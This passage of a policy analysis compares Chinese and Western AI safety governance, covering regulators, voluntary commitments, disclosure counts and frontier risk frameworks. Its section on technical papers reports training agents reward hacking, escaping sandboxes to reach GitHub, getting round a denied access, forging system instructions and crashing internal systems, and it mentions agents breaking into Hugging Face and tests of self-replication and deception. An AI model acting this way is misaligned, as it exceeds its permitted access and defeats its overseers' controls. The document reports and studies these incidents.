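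TC260 warns that cyber attacks could happen without a malicious user, because an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system and then do so. In severe cases, the committee says, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

The framework still covers much more than catastrophic risk. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, cites threats to ideological security and limits on carbon emissions as examples. TC260 also counts supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk.

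Officials admit that testing has not caught up. After the release, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped draft version 3.0, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026, on 央广网, the website of China's national radio). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft it, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This would give outsiders a regular role, but the tests Wang listed cover cybersecurity and safeguards, not dangerous capabilities.

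### From guidance to binding standards for agents

If some of this guidance becomes binding, it will most likely be through policy on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes autonomously and keep the final say. Outlook India calls the policy "rules", but it cannot create penalties unless it has the legal rank of a formal rule.

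Under the appendix on agents in version 3.0, as OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person should approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. The commentary compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff. China has also issued a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, whose GB/Z prefix marks it as a technical guide.

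The mandatory standard now being drafted would carry more weight. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that it would be the world's first of its kind. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, evade safety limits and attack real production systems. Her agency guides TC260's work, so the standard may well address such behaviour. But it could also cover only permissions, logs and user consent, without requiring anyone to measure how well an agent can hack.

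Concordia AI reports that TC260's priorities for 2026 include further standards on grading AI applications, assessing companies' safety maturity, agent safety, and safeguards. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control do not appear in the headings, though the standard on agents could cover loss of control.

The committee has also begun to adapt its advice to particular sectors. TC260's January 2026 practice guide on the secure use of AI was drafted partly by data centres and institutes under the health, education, transport and emergency authorities, two large state banks, Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei. This fits the plan for sector regulators to write their own detailed versions. It also draws attention towards the uses of AI in hospitals and banks, and away from what a frontier model can do before it is put to use.

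### The prospects for an AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law, but two groups of legal scholars have each drafted one. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined the fourth version of its "Model Law" in early 2026. Concordia AI reports that this version would require developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, to monitor and assess risks and to take technical measures against possible catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The scholars would extend these duties to agents.

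The second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in 2024. In 2026 the group called for technical safety standards for frontier AI, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas. Their proposals would fill most of the gaps described above but have no official status.

The government's intentions are uncertain. In 2025 Geopolitechs judged that the CAC had become cautious about new binding laws and preferred to exert influence through TC260's yearly updates. In August 2026, however, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Such research can go on for years, and an official speaking at the UN has reason to present his government as active.

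### Does any duty depend on dangerous capability?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has claimed that no binding Chinese duty depends on a model's dangerous capability. The main rules support this claim. They require a review before launch when a service reaches the public, labels when content comes from AI, and a report when an incident has caused damage. A company whose model can break into well-defended networks has the same duties under these rules as a company with a weak chatbot. The closest thing to an exception is the framework's grades, which take account of intelligence but are not binding.

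Most Western frontier laws decide whom they cover by the amount of computation used in training, so they do not measure dangerous capability either. They use computation because developers can calculate it in advance and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and apply their fullest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has the clearest exception, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable.

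These laws differ from the Chinese rules in what they require of a developer once they apply. The EU requires developers to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk.

| Jurisdiction | Main duty | Trigger | Disclosure | Enforcement |
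|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing; incident reports | Public service that could influence opinion; damage from an incident | To the authorities | CAC can suspend a service; fines under other laws |
| EU | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Mainly to the EU's AI Office; public summary of training data | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to restrict or recall models |
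| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California | Same pattern as California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

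China and California differ less on incident reports than Colville's comparison might suggest. California also keeps individual reports out of the public record and will publish only anonymised summaries. But it counts some warning signs as critical incidents even if they have caused no injury. For example, a critical incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which China's generative AI measures do not cover.

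The Western laws also have weaknesses. A developer in California largely chooses its own thresholds, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. The CAC can suspend a service, which could hurt a company much more if it ever did so over a catastrophic risk.

Some Chinese developers may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Releasing a model's weights openly does not remove the duties for models with systemic risk. A Chinese company above the threshold for systemic risk could therefore have to give the AI Office an assessment of dangerous capabilities that no Chinese regulator requires.

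## What have Chinese developers promised, and what do they publish?

Chinese AI companies have made two main sets of voluntary public safety promises, one through a Chinese industry body and one at an international summit. Most leading Chinese developers signed the industry body's commitments. Only three Chinese companies signed the summit's, and by December 2025 none of the three had published the safety framework it had promised. A review of 857 Chinese model releases found published safety results for only 31. Some companies have been more open about how their AI agents misbehave in training.

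### The industry alliance's commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance that helps CAICT recruit companies for its tests. Concordia AI names eight of them: the young model developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI; the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei; and iFlytek, an older AI company.

The signatories agreed to set up clear processes for finding and reducing risks throughout a model's development, and made six more specific pledges. Each company would put resources into a dedicated safety team and test its models rigorously, for instance by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It would better protect both its data and the software and hardware its AI runs on. It would also become more transparent, make outside oversight possible, and do research on frontier safety,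 especially for agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls).

A company could keep most of these promises without running a dangerous-capability test. In Concordia AI's summary, the testing pledge doesn't specify a danger, so a company could arguably meet it by checking for politically sensitive answers, which it must do anyway for the CAC's review. The two security pledges would help protect a dangerous model's weights from theft, but most leading Chinese developers release their weights publicly. Only one of the six pledges, the one on research, refers directly to frontier safety, and a company could fulfil it with papers that never affect a model's release.

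In a more pointed follow-up in early 2025, CAICT encouraged signatories to share details of their safety teams and test data, as well as their methods for evaluating risk. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for, which thresholds apply and what it will do when a model crosses one. CAICT wanted the answers to compile best practices for the industry, not to check each company's compliance in public. If the companies replied, their answers do not seem to be public.

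Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions them alongside TC260's framework.

### Three Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments

The international promise is seven months older and narrower. In May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with one Chinese company, Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, including 01.AI and MiniMax. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

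Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures the severe risks of its frontier models. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not mitigate severe risks, according to the news report *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024). The AIIA's signatories made no comparable promise, and Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risk. The Seoul text also set the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline.

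All three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, missed the deadline. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its March 2025 and December 2025 versions both listed the three among the companies that had signed but not published a framework. By December, 12 companies had published one, none of them Chinese. Some signatories outside China had not published one either, including Mistral of France, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

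Some signatories published something but still fell short of the commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded in February 2025 that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met them, naming Mistral, Meta and xAI. Z.ai did worse than most. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that, by the deadline, a tracker had found no evidence that Z.ai had acted in any of the five areas the commitments cover.

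Z.ai still advertised its signature in the prospectus for its January 2026 stock market listing, telling investors it was the only Chinese AI company to sign at the Seoul summit. In 2025, the US put Z.ai on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which Inferential Gap points out made it harder for the company to join international safety discussions. Z.ai could nevertheless have published a framework on its own website at any time.

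### Who has a framework, and how reviewers grade the companies

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote the most detailed Chinese framework, but neither is among the companies that lead the Chinese market. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The index does not cover ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax.

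For each edition, independent reviewers grade companies on the American school scale, where F is a fail. The summer 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas they are based on.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
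|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

Three American companies lead, but two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, rank ahead of the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, a grade that is more informative about catastrophic risk than the overall grade. It is based on what companies have done, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities, how hard they try to bring those capabilities out, and whether outsiders test a model before release.

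Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not the companies' own leadership on safety. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, an article on the winter edition, mentions two of the rules that earned credit, on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Neither rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities. Both companies do best on current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and performance on standard safety benchmarks. Chinese rules already cover some of these areas.

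The reviewers mostly had to judge companies by what they disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the reviewers could have missed good unpublished work at either company. Some indicators also give credit for joining initiatives that a Chinese company has less reason to join, such as reporting to the G7. Both factors may exaggerate the gap, but they could hardly account for all of it, since nothing stops a Chinese company from publishing a framework or a set of test results.

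The summer edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, just before Z.ai became more active. In an internal letter of 11 July, its co-founder Tang Jie announced plans to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A month later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Inferential Gap describes these as among the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer so far, and suggests that evidence of dangerous capabilities and money from the stock market have made safety work easier to justify inside the company.

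That may turn out to be right, but the letter also had to justify expensive long-term research to investors, after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares and during a share sale that raised about $4 billion. A research budget also doesn't specify which result would stop a release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department.

### Two counts of published safety results

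A company without a framework can still publish tests of its models. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis reported how often companies do so, based on a review of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The models came from nine companies, the seven developers introduced earlier plus Baidu and StepFun. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research.

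The researchers recorded when each model became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results specific to that model. They counted any number or substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They did not count general statements that a company had tested its model.

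SemiAnalysis found safety test results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine, about 1%, had results available at or before launch, when customers could still use them to decide whether to adopt the model. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Neither news article explains how SemiAnalysis classed the remaining 13. They may have come with claims about testing that were too vague to count as results, but this is a guess.

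Concordia AI, which counted developers rather than releases, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release within a year.

Concordia AI's figure of half of developers is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6% of releases. Five developers could produce Concordia AI's figure with one tested release each, and SemiAnalysis found 31, though over a longer period. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results only for the largest, Concordia AI counts the company as disclosing, while SemiAnalysis counts one release with results and nine without. SemiAnalysis's rate is also lower because its sample includes models from before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

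SemiAnalysis therefore warned against ranking the nine companies by their rates. A company that gives each model size its own name will look more secretive than one that groups sizes together. The count by release is more useful to someone about to download a particular Chinese model. It suggests that they will probably find no safety results for that model, even if the developer has published some for another. Concordia AI's figure is better for judging how many companies publish any safety results.

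Both figures can make the position on catastrophic risk look better than it is. SemiAnalysis accepted results on toxic language or privacy, so even the 31 releases may include few tests of dangerous capability. DeepSeek, for example, published a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* DeepSeek was candid to publish such an unflattering rate, but it measures the model's safeguards, not its dangerous capabilities.

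More importantly, SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber attacks, biology and loss of control. A developer may still have published tests for one of them. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards for some of their major launches. These reports describe the tests and safeguards for a named model and often cover several catastrophic risks.

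SemiAnalysis gave no comparable rate for American developers, so it is unclear how far 3.6% falls below theirs. American companies also release small variants and updates, so their rate by the same method would probably be well under 100%. Their reporting is also incomplete on other measures. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, Stanford's AI Index found that most frontier laboratories do not report comparable safety results, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks the index tracks.

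### Tests that may exist in private

Chinese developers may test more than they publish. SemiAnalysis cautioned that it had measured only what an outside reader can verify. DeepSeek states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems to manage risk. A count like SemiAnalysis's would also miss most results from CAICT's programme because, as ChinAI notes, they are anonymous.

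The evidence for private tests of dangerous capabilities is much weaker. In *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a contributor passed on an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs such tests before each new model without telling outsiders. The contributor thought it less than 20% likely that DeepSeek runs tests as good as the best available. Neither statement comes with evidence that a reader could check.

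A company can report which risks it tested, how hard the testers tried and whether the model passed, while withholding details that could be dangerous, such as a full account of how the model helped with a biological task. Even an unpublished test protects the public if the developer acts on a bad result. But disclosure matters particularly for open-weight models, because a business that runs one on its own servers takes over much of the responsibility for safeguards and cannot base them on results it has never seen.

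### What the technical papers admit about agents

Chinese developers have disclosed more about reward hacking, a problem that also interferes with their engineering. An AI agent in training receives a score for completing tasks, and reward hacking occurs when it finds a way to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted. Colville, who compared the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026, gives the classic example from 2016. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in which it earned points by hitting targets. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

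Today's agents can write code and use networks, so the same habit has wider consequences. Software engineers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and other systems. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported that agents used network connections available inside the sandbox to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, and explained that more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

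DeepSeek's account is the most detailed. When its engineers denied an agent access to GitHub, the agent reached it through other channels. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

In June 2026 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the company's main models, wrote that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal. In late September Alibaba Token Hub, which includes the Qwen team, tested how readily models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to leave a sandbox to obtain answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried.

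This comparison has two limitations. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and the American companies, so it had an interest in how the models ranked, although it did report its own model's attempts. The researchers also measured only how inclined a model is to leave its sandbox, which depends partly on its training. They did not measure whether any attempt succeeded or whether a model has the skill to break out of a well-built sandbox.

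Other companies leave more out. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots, but in its posts on the M2 and M3 models it does not say whether agents also tried to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot described its trouble controlling Kimi K3 without mentioning attempts to leave the sandbox. But when the American start-up Frontier Security ran K3 in August in a sandbox that accidentally allowed access to some websites, the model immediately went to GitHub.

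None of the papers describes an agent that broke through a properly configured sandbox or damaged another organisation's systems, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has shown that this happened. American laboratories have disclosed more serious incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But the American companies may have had more capable agents, or may simply have disclosed more, so this difference does not show that Chinese agents are better behaved. Technical papers are also a poor source of evidence about serious incidents, because their authors choose what to include and write mainly to explain how they built the model.

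### Western companies have weakened their promises

Western developers have published more, but they have also taken back written promises. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

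Such a condition can be defended, because a careful company that stops while less careful ones continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But the condition also releases the company from its promise when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. It is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, where the companies said they would not develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they could not mitigate. News reports of that promise mentioned no exception for when a competitor goes ahead.

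A published framework may also have little force inside the company. Reviewers for the index complained that Western frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which body could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

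Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they favour being able to slow or halt work on frontier models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these offers depend on several well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping together on the same terms, which others must be able to verify. A developer that publishes neither its thresholds nor its test results could not easily show that it had kept to such an agreement, so Chinese companies' silence gives American ones a further reason not to stop.

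The Western retreat is easy to document because anyone can compare version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with the previous version and see which promise was removed. DeepSeek may have tightened or abandoned its internal rules over the same period, but outsiders have no earlier version to compare.

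## How do Chinese and Western frameworks decide that a model is too dangerous?

A frontier safety framework should settle in advance which findings about a model's dangerous abilities lead its developer to release it anyway, restrict it or stop work on it. The most detailed Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones according to what a model can do, who might misuse it and where it runs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds mainly for what a model can do, and then decide which safeguards a model above a threshold needs. The Western companies wrote their policies for themselves, whereas the Chinese framework is a template that binds only developers that adopt it.

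### The Chinese framework, stage by stage

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their risk management framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the six stages of version 2.0: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the paper as a companion framework for open-weight models.

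In the identification stage, assessors work out what could go wrong. The project page of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* groups risks by where the threat comes from. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine control. Loss of control also includes gradual cases in which people hand over more and more oversight without any rebellion by the AI. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and society's institutions.

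The thresholds are the red and yellow lines. Version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines for cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. It sets none for accidents or most systemic risks, although it identifies them as risks. For example, when Shanghai AI Lab tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, it counted collusion as a systemic risk and assigned no zone, because it could not judge the danger from one model's capability alone.

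Developers should assess a model's risks before they start building it and again before release, and then monitor it in use so that they can build its successor more safely. The aim of this analysis is to find out whether the model has crossed a yellow line.

In the evaluation stage, assessors use these findings to place the model in a zone.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
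|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra protection | Strengthen safeguards, require specific authorisation and control access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen |

If the risk is too high, the developer adds protection and reassesses the model until the risk is acceptable. To mitigate the risks of a yellow model, the developer checks users' identities, restricts the model's inputs and outputs, and oversees where and how customers deploy it. These measures all depend on the developer controlling access, so open-weight models needed a companion text. The chapter on internal governance covers risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability.

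Version 2.0 keeps the lines and zones of version 1.0 but separates chemical and biological risks, which the lab's 2025 tests had combined. The companion is the larger addition, because most leading developers in China give up the control that the yellow zone depends on. Version 1.5, released between the two, was mainly a new round of tests on more recent models.

### What it takes to cross a line

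Tse and colleagues define red lines as "unacceptable outcomes" and yellow lines as "early-warning indicators". Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test report defines a yellow line more specifically as a threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome.

For example, the lab tested for self-replication by checking whether an agent could install a complete working copy of itself on another machine "without human supervision". To succeed, the agent had to copy its weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in. Success in a closed test is evidence that the agent has crossed a yellow line, because it shows that the agent can carry out a scenario that could lead to loss of control. For self-replication and deception, the lab placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone and none in the red.

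Evidence that a model has crossed a red line would have to show that people could lose control of it, for example because it can break into ordinary cloud servers, obtain computing power without permission, and restart its copies faster than anyone could shut them down. One successful copy in a laboratory is not nearly enough evidence.

Because a red line describes an outcome, assessors have to predict it rather than wait to observe it. They base their predictions on test results and assumptions about attackers and defences, and two careful teams could make different predictions from the same results.

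Shanghai AI Lab leaned towards caution when its evidence was inconclusive. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to make a stronger claim. Several Western developers added safeguards to their own models in 2025 on similar grounds. But the Shanghai lab was testing models that other companies had already released, so it could not impose the controlled access that the yellow zone calls for.

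### Environment, threat source and capability

Assessors decide how close a model is to a line by looking at three things together, which the framework abbreviates as E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is where the model works, including its users, rules and oversight. The threat source (T) is anyone or anything that could set off the harm, such as a criminal, an operator's mistake or a flaw in the model. The enabling capability (C) is the set of abilities that make the harm possible.

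A model that is good at finding flaws in software poses a different level of risk when a bank's security team runs it on an isolated network than when a company lets anonymous customers connect it to the internet. The capability is the same, but the environment and the threat source differ.

Assessors focus particularly on bottleneck capabilities, without which a harmful plan would fail. In biology, a novice may find a procedure online and still fail because something goes wrong in the lab. Shanghai AI Lab therefore tested whether models could find errors in biological protocols, as well as what they know about pathogens.

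Western developers use similar reasoning to set their thresholds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends mapping the pathways from a model to severe harm. Developers start with a broad catastrophic context and narrow it to specific outcomes where a model might help an attacker. Western companies usually turn the result into a capability threshold, while the Chinese framework still considers the environment and threat source in its final judgement.

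That makes the Chinese method more realistic, but harder to check. The open-weight companion adds a fourth dimension, society's resilience, and recommends judging all four together rather than testing each separately. A model then crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but unacceptable in one that does not. This is a sensible way to describe risk, but a developer under pressure to release a model could overestimate society's resilience, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the developer wrong.

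The definition of capability is also ambiguous. Tse and colleagues define enabling capability as what a model makes possible without additional safeguards, but they also allow assessors to judge a proprietary model as its provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. The same model could therefore be yellow under the strict definition and green under the exception, so a green rating alone does not show whether a model lacks dangerous capabilities or has safeguards that restrain them. The lab's 2025 tests in biology and chemistry likewise measured both what a model knew and how often it refused to answer.

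### The AI-45° Law

The framework says it follows the "AI-45° Law", a principle that *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out before version 1.0 was published. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a developer whose models gain as much in safety as in capability follows the 45-degree diagonal. If capability grows faster, the path bends away from the diagonal and risk builds up. The lab's 2026 test report (Liu et al.) describes the law as a balance between safety and capability.

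The law is only a rule that developers ought to follow. Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can measure whether a model is on the diagonal. For example, a ten-point rise in a benchmark score is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in a refusal rate.

Under the 2024 paper's proposal, models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while models above it would need stricter assurance and safety protocols. The paper intended the line to complement policies such as Anthropic's, and said that scientists would first have to agree on where the boundaries lie. They have not yet agreed, and METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus even on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

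### Three Western policies

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first company policy followed that September. A typical policy sets capability thresholds and commits the company to protect the model's weights from theft, prevent misuse, and stop deployment if the model develops a dangerous capability before safeguards are in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most policies cover biological, chemical and related weapons, advanced hacking, and autonomous behaviour. The policies differ in how often companies test, how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold, and how drastic a response they promise. Some mention deleting a model's weights, while others mention only a pause.

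OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the simplest structure. Version 2, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified those safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so these terms may change.

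Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems. The first weapons threshold, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The second, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons that could do even more damage. The policy sets no formal threshold for cyber attacks, although Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability.

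Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines Critical Capability Levels as thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. The company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level, a purpose similar to that of the Chinese yellow line. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

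| Framework | Domains | What triggers action | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2.0 | Cyber, biological, chemical, persuasion, loss of control | A yellow or red line | The developer's own committees and review boards | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled access; red: suspension |
| Anthropic, 3.0 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | A capability threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and Risk Reports, but no unconditional pause |
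| OpenAI, 2 | Biological and chemical, cyber, self-improvement | High or Critical capability | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | High: safeguards before release; Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Biological, chemical and related weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A Critical Capability Level, with an earlier alert | Internal governance bodies | Protection of the weights and a safety case before release |

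Each of these policies works from a list of known dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that graded company policies, counts this as a weakness across the industry, because a model with unprecedented abilities may be dangerous in a way that no list includes. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to look for new categories of risk. Few companies have since made a similar commitment.

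Companies' policies also often don't state explicitly why a threshold lies where it does or how test results translate into the severity of harm, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). Western thresholds are more precise than the Chinese framework's holistic judgement, but someone still has to decide whether a score on a hacking test means that a model has reached one. The Chinese approach is therefore less of an exception than it first appears.

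### What a high verdict leads to

OpenAI has released a model that it rated Critical, its highest level. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began rolling the model out. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

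OpenAI's "critical" label therefore differs from the Chinese framework's "red" zone. A red-zone model should not go on sale until its risk has come down, whereas OpenAI's label describes what Astra can do and still applies after the company has added safeguards. With its cyber abilities restricted, the released model looks most like a yellow-zone case, in which a developer allows controlled access to a model it considers dangerous. An assessor using the Chinese framework could still call Astra red, for example if criminals seemed likely to get past the restrictions.

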